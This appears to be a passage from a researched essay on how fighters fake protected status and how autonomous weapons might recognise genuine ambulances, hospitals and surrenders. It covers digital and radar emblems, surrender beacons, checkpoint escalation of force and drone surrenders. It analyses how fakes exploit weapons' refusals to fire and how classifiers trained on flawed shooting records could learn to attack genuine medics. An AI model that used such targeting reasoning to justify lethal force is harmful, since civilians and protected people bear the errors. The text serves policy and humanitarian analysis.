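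Pretexts and real fakes can also reinforce each other. Each proven fake makes the next accusation more believable, and an army that repeats unproven accusations may convince its own soldiers. If developers estimate the number of fakes from the army's accusations, they will set the threshold too high. The earlier example had 1,000 genuine ambulances and ten fakes. With the weaker evidence, and with a genuine crew's lives counted as 20 times as important as stopping a fake, an army that wrongly believed there were 500 fakes would choose a threshold that led it to attack about two genuine ambulances and stop only two of the ten fakes. With the correct number, it would have attacked almost no ambulances, real or fake.

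### What researchers have measured

Ideally, a study would compare how often soldiers wrongly shot civilians before and after a known case of faked protected status, in units that had heard about it and units that had not. The available figures from Iraq do not allow this comparison. Human Rights Watch's *Hearts and Minds* estimated that US forces killed 94 civilians in Baghdad in questionable circumstances in 2003, after President Bush had declared major combat over. This total cannot show how many of them would have lived if nobody had ever pretended to be a civilian.

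The best measurement of how a fake affects trust comes from medicine. In July 2011, Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its hunt for Osama bin Laden. The Taliban used the news to discredit vaccines and vaccinators. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) compares children of different ages in districts with different levels of support for Islamist parties. It estimates that vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 per cent in districts with strong Islamist support (90th percentile) relative to those with weak support (10th percentile).

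The method, called difference-in-differences, is meant to separate the effect of the ruse from other changes in Pakistan. Suppose that before the news, 60 per cent of children got a vaccine both in districts with weak Islamist support and in districts with strong support. Afterwards the rate is 55 per cent where support is weak and 40 per cent where it is strong. The five-point fall might have happened anyway, because of floods or a shortage of nurses, so the researchers attribute only the additional 15 points to the ruse and the campaign against vaccines. This works if the two kinds of district would otherwise have changed in the same way. It also misses any harm that was equal everywhere, so the total effect on trust may have been larger.

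The study measured the trust of parents deciding whether to vaccinate their children. Their position is very different from that of a soldier with seconds to decide whether to shoot, so we cannot use the percentages to estimate how many more ambulances soldiers would attack after a fake. But the study does show that news of a single deception can change how large numbers of people treat a genuine humanitarian service, including people who were nowhere near the deception. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann also conclude that groups with an interest in spreading mistrust can magnify the effect. In a war, the deceived army's own government may be such a group, since publicising the enemy's perfidy helps to justify the fighting.

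### From soldiers to machines

Armies may already be building this kind of suspicion into their use of drones. *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by a journalist who had spent time with Ukrainian drone units, reports that Russian troops have carried out operations in civilian clothes and vehicles, and that Ukraine responded by changing its drone-training protocols to treat relatively ambiguous targets as threats. The journalist does not describe the new protocols in detail, and human operators were still authorising strikes, so this is evidence more about instructions to people than about software. A Ukrainian soldier also told him that AI guidance locks onto a vehicle whether or not it is civilian.

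Fear of deception was only one motive. The same soldier argued that Ukraine should retaliate in kind for Russian violations, and his reasoning would apply even if he could tell every civilian from every fighter. A combat AI has no desire for revenge, but its owners may, and they decide what it treats as a threat.

The same article describes Russian commanders sending wounded men, some on crutches, back into combat. Their injuries were real, but a drone operator who has watched them attack may stop treating a limp as a sign that a man can no longer fight, and a model trained on footage of these attacks could learn to do the same.

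Machines would avoid some of the mistakes in Shejaiya. They don't get frightened after a week of ambushes, and tank noise would not stop a networked weapon from receiving an order to hold fire. Software could have put the note, the cries and the signs on one map within minutes. It could also wait, since Halevi's "moment of examination before firing" puts nobody in danger if the gun is unmanned and has no troops behind it. These advantages all depend on how the software interprets the signals. If it had learned from earlier lures in Gaza that a cry for help usually means a trap, it would have marked all three signals as traps.

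Charlton's soldiers became suspicious of young men in vehicles but let women and children pass. Other soldiers in Iraq held their fire when they saw hostages. People often limit their suspicion in this way without being told to, because they feel pity or notice that a situation is different. A model applies the same suspicion wherever the army uses it, unless its training or rules limit that suspicion.

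The model would also learn from reports written by soldiers who had just shot someone. In Rafah, the army at first counted three paramedics as Hamas members and corrected this only after an inquiry. Suppose soldiers shoot 100 people for faking protected status, 30 of whom really were protected, and investigators examine ten of the cases and find three of the mistakes. The other 27 mistakes stay in the records as successfully detected fakes. A model trained on those records would learn to repeat the 27 errors and would score higher each time it did. To avoid this, the army would have to find out who the dead were before using the reports, and for most shootings it has never tried.

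## Authenticated emblems, surrender beacons and those who lack them

The hostages in Shejaiya could not prove who they were by writing or shouting, because Hamas could have written or shouted the same words. A painted red cross has the same weakness. An authenticated emblem is a protective signal whose origin can be checked, usually through a cryptographic signature that outsiders cannot forge. It gives a system better evidence, which can reduce both exploited refusals and wrongful rejections.

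The most developed example, the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM), protects computers. The ICRC has studied a digital version of the red cross since 2020 and chose this design after nearly four years of consultations, according to its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*. Other researchers have proposed signals that a missile or drone could read from a hospital, a vehicle or a surrendering soldier.

### How the digital emblem works

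ADEM marks machines and services on a network, such as a hospital's patient database. Under *ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026), the hospital issues its own emblem, a short statement that lists the protected machines' network addresses and the emblem's start and expiry dates. The hospital signs the statement with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed it and that nobody has changed it since.

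A forger can also create a key, so the signature alone proves little. An authority, such as a state or an aid organisation, therefore signs an endorsement, a second statement that links the public key to the hospital's name and states that the hospital is entitled to issue emblems. The authority can restrict the endorsement to certain addresses or limit how long each emblem lasts.

Before damaging a server, a military hacker looks up the emblem for its address and grades the emblem by checking its dates and every signature in the chain. Unsigned and invalid emblems get the lowest grades, and an emblem endorsed by an authority whose key the hacker already trusts gets the highest.

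An attacker won't check for a digital emblem if checking gives him away. Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Emblems*, a draft list of requirements for an internet standard, assume that armed forces will usually check machines they already plan to attack. If the owner of a machine could detect these checks, they would warn him of the attack. The draft therefore requires that nobody who could exploit a check can detect it. One way to do this is to put the emblem in the domain name system, the directory that computers use to find websites, where an attacker's query could look like thousands of others.

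ADEM requires organisations to record their main keys in public logs so that misuse is traceable. An organisation cannot then deny having used a key, or show different keys to different people. If a state endorses a "hospital" whose server turns out to be guiding drones, the other side can publish the signatures to show who vouched for it, but must still prove what the server was doing.

Hiding the check makes it harder to hold attackers to account. After an attack, a hospital might prove that its emblem was available at the time, but it would need a record of who checked the emblem to prove that the attacker had read it. Fainchtein and colleagues acknowledge that giving the hospital this record would break the secrecy requirement.

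### Tying the emblem to one machine

A valid signature shows who issued an emblem, but not what the marked machine does. Liskij, Ding and colleagues point out in *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) that ADEM also relies on honest network administrators. A dishonest one could give a hospital's address to a military server, or route military traffic through a hospital computer. A hacker would then see a genuine emblem and spare a machine in military use.

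Their alternative uses a sealed area of the computer's processor, designed to keep its contents hidden even from the administrator. A neutral organisation such as the ICRC installs a key there. Whenever the computer opens an encrypted connection, the sealed area adds a token that depends on the memory of the program making the connection. A hacker who has already planted a program on the computer can have that program contact his own server, then use the token to confirm that the program and the sealed area are on the same machine. The computer handles every encrypted connection the same way, so neither it nor the administrator can detect the check.

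Liskij and colleagues built a prototype that added about 144 milliseconds to each connection. They also used verification software to prove that an unprotected machine cannot pass as a protected one, provided nobody extracts the key from the processor. Researchers have found ways to extract keys from such processors.

The scheme requires a hacker to break into a hospital's computer to learn that it is protected. D'Cunha and Vignati, who advise the ICRC, write in *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (2026) that interfering with medical equipment or compromising the ICRC's databases violates IHL. A careful intrusion might disturb nothing, but a design that makes intrusion the normal way to check is in tension with that rule. The token also doesn't show how people use the machine, and a genuine hospital server could still help to direct artillery.

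### Trials and standards

Kwik and Wiese report in a Lieber Institute article that a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre had tested ADEM at an exercise by December 2025, but they do not describe the results. They expect that although autonomous defence agents might learn to imitate the ICRC, the agents would be extremely unlikely to fake this kind of emblem.

States have encouraged work on a digital emblem but have not promised to honour it. In October 2024 the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which brings together the 196 parties to the Geneva Conventions, adopted by consensus a resolution asking the ICRC to keep consulting to "further assess and clarify the specific purpose and technical feasibility" of the emblem. Nearly 160 technology companies then pledged to champion the emblem. In December 2025 the parties to the 1954 Hague Convention, which protects cultural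 property in war, also expressed support for a digital emblem.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, started a working group on digital emblems in July 2025. Under the charter in IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*, the group must complete a list of requirements, then an overall architecture, then a protocol. It had planned a final review of the requirements for November 2025, but they were still a draft in July 2026. That month the ICRC launched the second phase of its digital emblem project in Geneva, as reported in Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026).

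The ICRC intends to work with states to bring the emblem into IHL once the technical standards are final. Digital Watch's *Law, Tech, Humanity, and Trust* lists options ranging from amending an existing protocol to special agreements between the parties to a war.

None of this would yet help a drone decide whether an ambulance is genuine. The IETF group's initial standard will cover only things with an internet domain name, and the group's charter excludes short-range methods such as Bluetooth and scannable codes.

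### A radar emblem for hospitals

*A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024), funded by the German defence ministry, proposes an emblem for physical targets. It illustrates the need with a photograph of two British armoured vehicles of the same model, one used by engineers and the other by medics. Only small painted crosses distinguish them, and a missile that navigates by radar or heat might not detect the crosses.

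For a hospital, the check would work as follows.

1. The hospital continuously broadcasts a radar signal containing its position and a secure code.
2. An approaching weapon receives the signal and uses satellite navigation to work out where it is in relation to the hospital.
3. The weapon asks a database whether a protected facility is registered at that position and whether the code is authentic.
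4. It sends a radio query to an electronic tag at the hospital and waits for the reply.
5. If the reply arrives, the weapon abandons the attack and steers clear.

The hospital might also get up to 30 seconds' warning, which could let some people escape if the weapon did not turn away.

A successful check proves that somebody registered a protected facility at that place and that the right equipment is there. A fighter who copied the code and broadcast it from a barracks would fail the check. But the check cannot detect ammunition in a hospital's basement, and a barracks that a state had registered as a hospital would pass every step.

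Each step can also fail at a real hospital. Suppose the broadcast, the database and the tag each work 95 per cent of the time, independently. A weapon that required all three would recognise only 86 per cent of genuine hospitals. A weapon that accepted any one would recognise nearly all of them, but an enemy would need to fake only one of the three. Hinck and colleagues suggest referring unclear cases to a human, but concede that the pause would give the target time to defend itself and perhaps destroy the weapon.

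Better proof of a hospital's location may not be enough to protect it. The hospitals hit in Yemen, and one that US forces struck in Afghanistan in 2015, had already reported their locations, according to *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*. A weapon that checked the no-strike list itself might have prevented some of these attacks.

Moving vehicles are harder to protect because they have no fixed position to record in a database. Hinck and colleagues recommend short-range tags for armoured ambulances, but a fast missile would have little time to read one.

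### Whiteflag and the limits of a permanent record

*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* describes a different approach, the Whiteflag protocol, a free standard for messages between armies, aid organisations and civilians. These messages include protective signs, emergency calls and status reports. A hospital could send its location, and a weapon or a command post could read it. Whiteflag stores messages on a blockchain, a shared record that participants can add to but almost never alter.

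The protocol can prove who sent a message, when they sent it and that nobody has changed it, but not that the message is true. Messages stay on record permanently, so an army that ignored one from a hospital would find it hard to claim later that the hospital had never sent it, but a false report of a hospital would also stay on record. Developers tested the protocol to level 5 on a nine-level scale of technological readiness, meaning it worked technically but needed further trials in realistic operations.

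Scholz and his co-authors would judge whether messages are true by combining them with other evidence. They describe software that groups similar sources so that many colluding accounts cannot outweigh everyone else. This grouping might also weaken honest reports, because twenty villagers who report the same new clinic from the same place could look much like twenty accounts run by one person.

Sending messages may put civilians in danger from a party to the war, so the proposal considers hiding senders' identities. But the better it hides them, the less sure the recipient can be of who sent a message.

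### Surrender beacons

Soldiers could also signal surrender electronically. Sparrow considers an international agreement under which every military unit would carry a beacon to broadcast a standard surrender signal on an agreed frequency. An autonomous weapon could detect this signal far more easily than raised hands. He finds the idea plausible for aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles, where a beacon would also help crews surrender to humans. He finds it less plausible for every infantry unit, let alone every soldier, and "wildly implausible" for militias and insurgents.

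A surrender beacon proves that somebody switched it on, and a digital signature could prove which army issued it, but neither shows whether the soldiers will resume fighting once the weapon has gone. Beacons therefore make a surrender easier to recognise but do almost nothing against feigned ones. If a platoon shares one beacon, a soldier who wants to give up while his comrades fight on can't use it without signalling that they are surrendering too.

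Sparrow's main objection is that beacons solve the problem of recognising surrender only if other ways of surrendering stop counting. If raised hands and white flags remain valid, a weapon must still recognise them, which is the difficulty beacons were meant to remove. To avoid it, states would have to agree that soldiers remain lawful targets until they activate a beacon. A soldier who had lost his beacon, or whose battery had died, would then have no way to surrender to the weapon.

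Sparrow thinks it is debatable whether such a policy would be acceptable. It seems to conflict with the ban on ordering that there be no survivors, because the machine would fail to recognise some surrenders that would be clear to any person. But no policy can ensure that every attempt to surrender succeeds, and designers might argue that they had done enough by building weapons that recognise the agreed signal. This argument is weakest where the weapon has a camera that can see a soldier's raised hands.

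Beacons suit hospital ships better. A warship that stops fighting to take on the wounded has the power and equipment to broadcast its new role, and Sparrow thinks it is reasonable to expect the crew to do so.

### Signals that attract attacks

All these signals also help an enemy who wants to hit a hospital. He can use a radar beacon readable from a hundred kilometres away to aim, and he could get the whole list of protected sites from a database. Hinck and colleagues note that attackers have struck medical facilities even after the facilities sent out their coordinates. Some of those attacks were mistakes, but investigators have found evidence that Russia and Syria attacked medical facilities deliberately.

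Fainchtein and colleagues accept that displaying a digital emblem can increase the risk of attack. They therefore require that an issuer be able to remove it so completely that nobody can later tell it was ever there. Whiteflag, by contrast, keeps a permanent record, so a hospital that announced its location and then regretted it could send a correction but could not erase the original message.

Encryption doesn't fully solve this. Whiteflag lets senders restrict a message to recipients they trust, but the army that most needs to know about a hospital is usually the one fighting the hospital's own side. If the hospital doesn't trust that army, it has to choose between informing a possible attacker and remaining unmarked. Hackers who must stay hidden would also miss a digital emblem visible only to selected visitors, because they couldn't identify themselves to see it.

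Some real hospitals will therefore switch their emblems off, for the same reason that Danish medics in Afghanistan left off the red cross, so a missing signal may mean that the staff are afraid. D'Cunha and Vignati treat switching off as a legitimate choice, which the authority responsible for each user should make based on security and operational needs.

### Who would lack a valid token

Most people whom IHL protects would have no token of any kind. ADEM covers specially protected services such as hospitals, and civilians have no emblem to authenticate. A clinic's radar beacon stops working when the clinic loses power, which often happens in the same fighting that fills it with casualties.

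A machine that looked only for authenticated red crosses could miss even hospitals run by well-organised medical charities. According to Fainchtein and colleagues, most international medical charities use their own logos instead of the red cross, even where they could get permission to use it. An attacker who understands that a logo belongs to a medical charity owes its hospital the same protection as one marked with a red cross.

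Authenticated emblems may also fail to protect hospitals when enemies do not trust each other's authorities. Under Linker's design, those who check emblems choose which authorities to trust. His example is a military unit that trusts the keys of its own state and its allies. But the hospitals it might attack are mostly on the enemy's side, and the enemy's government will usually have endorsed them. The signatures would be valid, but no authority the unit trusts would have confirmed the hospital's status. The problem is worse for medics who serve an armed group that the unit's government regards as criminal. Endorsement by a neutral organisation would help, and ADEM allows several authorities to endorse the same hospital.

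The ICRC's advisers do not want any international body to control who may use the digital emblem, but Hinck and colleagues favour a central neutral authority for their radar emblem and suggest the ICRC. They see it as an advantage that this authority could cancel misused emblems, or even all the emblems of an offending side. Cancelling them all would be a severe form of class suspicion, since every genuine hospital on that side would lose its proof of protected status because of somebody else's fraud.

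### Can a missing token count for nothing?

An obvious safeguard would be a rule that a valid token may add protection but a missing one may never reduce it. This fits the law, because protection does not come from the emblem. It also fits the technical proposals. D'Cunha and Vignati describe the digital emblem as a complement to the painted one. Linker treats even an unsigned digital emblem as marking a protected service. Liskij and colleagues warn that an invalid token does not show that a device is unprotected, because someone may have tampered with it.

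Programmers could build this rule into a weapon by dividing its software into two parts. The first would assess a vehicle without any information about tokens, so a missing token could not lower the vehicle's score. If that assessment supported an attack, the second part would check for a valid token and stop the attack if it found one.

However, this rule does not stop fakes. An enemy who cannot forge a token can still paint a red cross on a lorry, and the weapon must treat that lorry as it would have without the token system. To also reduce the refusals to fire that enemies exploit, the army has to be stricter with vehicles that lack tokens.

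The earlier example had 1,000 genuine medical vehicles, ten fakes and fairly weak evidence. Suppose 900 of the genuine vehicles now get tokens that always work and that the enemy cannot obtain.

| Policy | Genuine vehicles rejected | Risk to a genuine vehicle without a token | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tokens, threshold of 0 | 23 | 2.3% | 5 |
| Tokens, threshold of 0 for the rest | 2 | 2.3% | 5 |
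| Tokens, threshold of 1 for the rest | 16 | 16% | 1.6 |

The second policy, which follows the rule, prevents most wrongful rejections but no exploited refusals. The third reduces both errors compared with having no tokens, so an army could truthfully report that authentication had made medics safer and fakes less successful. But the 100 genuine crews without tokens would be seven times as likely to be attacked as before. They would probably include the volunteers in borrowed vans, who were already the hardest to recognise.

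Pressure to adopt the third policy would grow as tokens spread. Once only ten genuine vehicles lacked one, the ten fakes would make up half of all vehicles without tokens. If only one genuine vehicle lacked a token, any vehicle without one would have a 9 per cent chance of being genuine, or about 1 per cent if its authenticity score was 0. A classifier that estimated probabilities accurately would therefore rate the last genuine crew without a token as probably fake, even though they had done nothing suspicious, because every other genuine crew had one.

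Keeping token information away from the classifier would not fully prevent this. Once tokens were common, a larger share of the vehicles still left to the classifier would be fakes. If the army retrained the software on those cases, it would become more likely to classify old vans with painted crosses as fakes. Operators might also come to distrust these vans on their own, and commanders might say that a real medic would have registered.

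The rule can therefore hold only if someone tests its effects. Before introducing authentication and regularly afterwards, an army could measure how often its weapons reject the protected status of people and vehicles that are genuinely entitled to it but have no token. If that share rises, a missing token has started to count against them, whatever the written policy. The army could still treat a missing token as a reason to look more closely when it has time, which would catch some fakes without making protection depend on having a token.

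### Tagging weapons instead of people

Hinck and colleagues also outline a design in which every portable weapon would carry a radio tag and an autonomous weapon would attack only where it detected one. It would treat anyone without a tag as protected, so farmers, volunteers and hospital patients would need no equipment. If a tag's battery died, the autonomous weapon would hold fire.

The system would be very hard to put in place. Every manufacturer would have to fit tags that use an internationally agreed frequency, and armies would have to add them to all existing portable weapons. Hinck and colleagues say that feasibility depends on all nations being willing to take part. Any side that refused would benefit, because weapons that relied on the tags would classify its fighters as civilians. A soldier could get the same benefit by removing the tag from his weapon. This is an extreme form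 of the compliance paradox, because fighters could fake protected status without sending a false signal.

Soldiers would also have reason to fear that the tags could reveal their positions. Hinck and colleagues propose a treaty against using the tags for tracking, though they doubt that tags would make soldiers much easier to find than existing technology does. Neither point would probably reassure an army under attack very much.

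A tag identifies a weapon, not the legal status of the person near it. A wounded soldier may be lying on his rifle, and medics may lawfully be armed. To separate such cases, Hinck and colleagues suggest software that learns to distinguish the movements of active soldiers from those of people who are injured or surrendering. They cite a study that used radio tags to detect unusual behaviour by elderly people at home, a setting very different from a battlefield. They acknowledge that fighters could learn which movements the software classifies as harmless and imitate them.

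## Checking before firing

In the worked example of 1,000 ambulances and ten fakes, the army could only attack a vehicle or let it pass. Real units usually have other options. They can follow the vehicle from a distance, look at it with another sensor, order it to stop, ask someone else to decide, or use limited force. All of these take time, which may also help the enemy.

Suppose the designers keep the hardened threshold of 1 but have the system use a second sensor to check every vehicle that scores below it. The second sensor's evidence is as good as the first's and independent of it, and the army attacks only if the vehicle scores below 1 again. About 167 of the 1,010 vehicles need this second check. The army then wrongly rejects 25 genuine vehicles instead of 159, but accepts 2.9 fakes instead of 1.6. With the original threshold of 0 and no second check, it rejected 23 genuine vehicles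 and accepted 5 fakes. The benefit shrinks if both sensors tend to make the same mistakes, for example because smoke blocks both.

### Responses short of an attack

A weapon can track a suspicious vehicle from a distance without contact with its base. This uses fuel and keeps the weapon from other tasks. Tracking can expose fakers who have to do something hostile, such as unload a mortar, but not those who drive ammunition into a closed garage. It is no use once the vehicle is seconds away from people it could harm. A drone following the false medical convoy in the Lieber Institute scenario would have seen the munitions launch, but perhaps too late to save the defenders.

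A second look might show that what looks like a patient on a stretcher is a crate, though it cannot show what anyone intends. Checking may require another aircraft or bring the weapon within range of enemy fire. DCAF suggests that a commander may reasonably have to use readily available night-vision goggles or binoculars to check whether enemy soldiers are surrendering, provided this does not compromise military objectives. By that standard, it would be hard to defend a weapon that had a second sensor and time to use it but fired without checking.

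Warnings and instructions can produce new evidence because people have to respond to them. A real ambulance crew loses only a few minutes by obeying an order to stop 200 metres away and get out, but a suicide bomber who obeys has given up his attack. A driver smuggling ammunition can obey as easily as the crew, so somebody still has to search his vehicle. Warnings also reveal the combat unit's position, and they fail if the other person can't see or hear them. Where IHL requires a warning, as it normally does before an attack on a misused medical unit, the combat unit cannot skip it just because it is inconvenient.

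The most popular safeguard is to have a human decide whether to fire. CNA (2018) noted that many people at international talks on autonomous weapons saw human control, especially over the trigger pull, as the panacea. South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry robot, built for the border with North Korea, fires if a human gives the command, according to Human Rights Watch.

Sparrow objects to relying on human permission partly because a robot that asks only about difficult cases will not ask about a surrender it has failed to recognise. Hardening could make this worse, since a system that confidently classifies raised hands as a trick would not refer the case to a human. Designers could avoid part of the problem by making the system refer every target that shows a protective signal, however fake the signal appears.

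Sparrow also objects that a robot that needs permission cannot attack when it has lost communications or when events move too fast for a human. Armies want autonomous weapons largely for these two situations. An army could let the weapon attack unmarked targets when the link is down but require it to hold fire on any target showing a protective signal. An enemy could then jam the link and display a red cross. The weapon could still track the target and attack if the target committed a hostile act, so the enemy would gain time but not permanent safety.

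A unit learns very little about whether a signal is fake by using limited force, because innocent people also run when someone shoots at them. Limited force is also dangerous. Sparrow points out that rubber bullets can hit people in the eye or temple and that gas can suffocate people with asthma, and he concludes that surrendered soldiers have a right not to be attacked even with these weapons. According to SlashGear's *Everything We Know About Samsung's Machine Gun Robots*, the SGR-A1 reportedly sounds an alarm, then fires rubber bullets, then live rounds. Lawfare adds that it can give spoken warnings and recognise when someone drops his weapon and raises his hands. If it misses those movements, it could fire rubber bullets and then live rounds at a surrendering soldier who has done nothing wrong.

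### Checkpoint reforms in Iraq

US forces in Iraq had such a sequence, called escalation of force. Soldiers were supposed to use horns, lights and flares first, then fire warning shots, then shoot at the tyres and engine, and aim at the driver only as a last resort. The procedure continued to fail after the checkpoint shootings of 2003.

Stars and Stripes' *U.S. seeks to reduce civilian deaths at Iraq checkpoints* (2006) reported more than 600 such incidents in eight weeks, with more than 30 Iraqi civilians killed and more than 60 injured. Soldiers shouted at drivers in English, and warning shots ricocheted. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Shots to the Heart of Iraq*, some checkpoints appeared on city streets without notice, so drivers could not prepare for them.

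Lieutenant General Peter Chiarelli, who became the second-ranking US commander in Iraq in January 2006, tried to give soldiers better evidence and more time. He wanted them to count the people in a car, because few if any suicide car bombers had carried passengers. His staff tested lasers that could attract a driver's attention without firing, and made videos explaining that an erratic driver might be a distracted mother. One brigade commander asked for signs, cones and spike mats well ahead of convoys. In April Chiarelli ordered senior commanders to investigate every serious casualty.

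Macdonald (2006), reporting for Reuters, obtained the military's figures for the months before and after these changes. The best count for later years comes from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which went through leaked US military logs by hand. Truthout's *Iraq* gives the Bureau's results, which the table shows as weekly averages.

| Period | Civilians killed per week | Basis |
|---|---|---|
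| 2005 | 7 | US military figures |
| 2005 | Just under 6 | Leaked logs |
| January 2006 | 4 | US military figures |
| June 2006 | 1 | US military figures |
| May 2006 to end of 2009 | 1.7 | Leaked logs |

Violence in Iraq was rising in the first half of 2006, so a general calm does not explain the fall in deaths. The reforms probably contributed, but it is not possible to tell from the figures which measure worked, and deaths had already fallen to four a week before Chiarelli ordered the investigations. Units that knew each death would lead to an inquiry also had a reason to report fewer deaths.

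The improvement looks smaller when injuries are counted along with deaths. The incidents of early 2006 killed or wounded more than 11 civilians a week. Democracy Now!'s *429 Iraqis Killed, Wounded at U.S. Checkpoints in Past Year* (2007) gives a total that averages about eight a week, roughly a quarter fewer.

Some soldiers feared that restraint would get them killed. Chiarelli received emails asking why he was changing the rules of engagement, and replied that he was not. He acknowledged that a gunner near Fallujah had recently saved many lives by firing at a car that turned out to be full of explosives. But according to Carnegie Council's *The Real Surge of 2007*, he argued that fewer civilian deaths would make soldiers safer, because the shootings were driving Iraqis to take up arms. The Real News Network reported that the leaked logs record 681 civilians and 13 coalition troops killed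 in these incidents between 2004 and 2009. Those totals do not show whether the reforms led to any soldiers' deaths, because nobody has divided the 13 deaths into those before and after the reforms.

Even shots meant to disable a car could be deadly. In Ramadi in June 2005, a car carrying 11 people ignored hand signals and kept coming at 40 to 45 miles an hour. Marines fired low, at the front grille, from about 100 metres. The shots killed seven people, two of them children, because the family had put its children on the floor.

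Soldiers also skipped steps. ACLU's *Documents received from the Department of the Army* describes the case of an Iraqi man who died of a bullet wound to the head after his car met an Army patrol. The investigating officer typed that the conduct was within the rules of engagement, but a handwritten statement on the same page reads "Proper escalation of force not used." Designers could prevent this in a machine by requiring it to complete each step before moving to the next. They would then need an exception for emergencies, and a sceptical army might define an emergency broadly.

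### Whether an uncrewed weapon can afford to wait

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines could be much more patient than these soldiers. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he argues that a robot doesn't have to protect itself when it is unsure what a target is, so it can follow a policy of "first-do-no-harm" instead of shooting first. Arkin (2015) adds that a robot could take far more risk than a soldier to find out whether someone is hostile.

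The argument is strong where soldiers fire mainly because they fear for their own lives. In 2003, a bomb in a taxi near Najaf killed the four soldiers who had gone to inspect it. If a robot had inspected the taxi, the bomb would have destroyed the robot instead, and soldiers would have had less reason to shoot at the next taxi.

However, a robot will wait before firing only if its owners allow it to. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, write that a robot can and should value civilian lives above its own existence, but concede that there is "no guarantee" it would have that capability. An army with few robots might program them to protect themselves because they are expensive. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan also accept that a robot could fire to defend soldiers under attack.

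That exception may cover a large share of cases, because Arkin wants robots to fight alongside soldiers rather than replace them. A robot guarding a checkpoint may have soldiers just behind it. At the speed of the car in Ramadi, a vehicle 100 metres away arrives in about five seconds. If the army put the robot 500 metres up the road, there would be more than 25 seconds to warn the driver and watch his response. Removing the crew helps here mainly because the army can put a machine where it would not want to put a person. The 2006 US handbook on traffic control similarly advised commanders to "shape situations to minimise the tough calls".

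Some attackers fake protected status to strike the people a weapon defends, not the weapon itself. If a bomber transmits a medical aircraft's code on its way to a city, the air defence battery can wait only while it can still stop the aircraft, however safe the battery itself is. It could use that time to challenge the aircraft by radio or get a fighter to take a closer look. An army that placed its radars further forward would have more time to do both.

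Cheap fakes can also exhaust a swarm's capacity to check. Suppose 20 drones guard a region and each needs ten minutes to investigate a suspicious vehicle, so together they can investigate 120 an hour. If 150 arrive every hour, the backlog grows by 30 an hour. After four hours, a new arrival has to wait an hour for a drone, and a real ambulance may be stuck in the queue with the fakes. No single delay puts an ambulance crew at risk, but the enemy can move real weapons while the drones are busy.

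The swarm could reduce the backlog by starting with the quickest checks. A camera can show in seconds that a false transponder code has no vehicle behind it. The drones could save the ten-minute checks for vehicles heading towards people. If the backlog still grew, the army would have to decide what to do with unchecked vehicles. Attacking them would let an enemy cause attacks on real ambulances by sending many fakes, while letting them through would give the enemy a reason to send more. Letting an unchecked vehicle through while tracking it would usually do less harm, unless it was about to reach people it could hurt, because the length of the queue is not evidence of whether a particular ambulance is genuine.

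### Tight and long leashes

How much checking a weapon should do also depends on what a human knew when he launched it. Sparrow says a weapon is on a "tight leash" if it hits soon after launch and chooses among a few targets that a human is already watching. The human can then look for signs of surrender himself. Sparrow compares this to a torpedo, which may travel for up to 40 minutes. If the target ship surrenders after the launch, Sparrow considers its destruction a tragedy but not a war crime.

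A weapon on a "long leash" may loiter for a long time and attack targets that nobody has individually selected. One example is an unmanned submarine ordered to attack all military shipping in a wide area. Such a weapon is more likely than one on a short leash to encounter someone who has surrendered, partly because it can attack more targets. If 1 per cent of enemy units surrender while the weapon is deployed, a weapon limited to two units has about a 2 per cent chance of encountering one that has surrendered. A weapon that encounters 200 units would find two that have surrendered, on average.

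On one view, this difference doesn't matter morally as long as the commander keeps the overall risk low enough. Sparrow replies that the duty to take precautions may be owed to each person whose life is at stake, in which case a low average risk does not satisfy it. He adds that using a weapon that cannot recognise surrender may come close to ordering that there be no survivors, even if the commander would gladly spare anyone who gave up. Sparrow says he remains conflicted.

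The long-leash weapon should do more checking on either view, because no human has looked at the particular target. A sceptical threshold may matter little for a tight-leash missile if someone has just examined the target carefully, but a loitering drone's refusal criteria may be the only protection a surrendering soldier has. Such a drone is also more likely to be out of contact, so it can't refer the decision to a human. Its owners would have to equip it to track, look again and give instructions on its own, or limit where it operates. Sparrow thinks the most promising limit is to use these weapons where surrender is very rare or easy to recognise, as in attacks on submerged submarines.

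### Surrendering to a drone

Soldiers were surrendering to aircraft long before the war in Ukraine. Common Dreams (2010) describes North Vietnamese soldiers who surrendered to US aircraft to escape napalm. The crews radioed ground troops, who took the soldiers prisoner. In 1991 Iraqi soldiers on an island near Kuwait City signalled their surrender to a US Navy drone, and coalition troops landed to capture them. During the later US war in Iraq, two insurgents climbed out of a truck to surrender to a helicopter crew. A military lawyer told the crew that people could not surrender to aircraft, and the crew killed them both. DCAF's study cites a commentator who called the advice "dogmatic and wrong".

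Ukraine created a procedure for surrendering to drones. Under its "I Want to Live" project, as DCAF described it in 2023, a Russian soldier contacts a hotline and receives instructions and coordinates. He goes there, waits for a drone and raises his hands when he sees it. The operator moves the drone up and down to acknowledge him, then slowly leads him to Ukrainian soldiers. If he loses sight of the drone, he has to wait for another. By January 2023 the project had received more than 4,000 requests to surrender, according to its spokesman, though that figure doesn't show how many soldiers completed a surrender.

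The instructions partly test whether the soldier is sincere. Raising his hands commits him to little, because he can pick up his rifle again. If he walks unarmed to a place the other side has chosen, under a drone that may be able to call for fire, he gives up most of his ability to fight. A man planning an ambush could still follow the drone with a hidden grenade, so the Ukrainians at the end of the route have to search him. In Mosul in 2017, Iraqi forces told Islamic State fighters who were feigning surrender to come forward in small groups. The fighters, who were planning a mass suicide attack, refused.

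This procedure also helps with the problem Sparrow raised about weapons that cannot take prisoners. The drone doesn't have to predict whether the soldier will rejoin the war in an hour, because it leads him to people who can hold him. The procedure works only if he can reach those people within the drone's short flight time and the route is safe from Russian fire.

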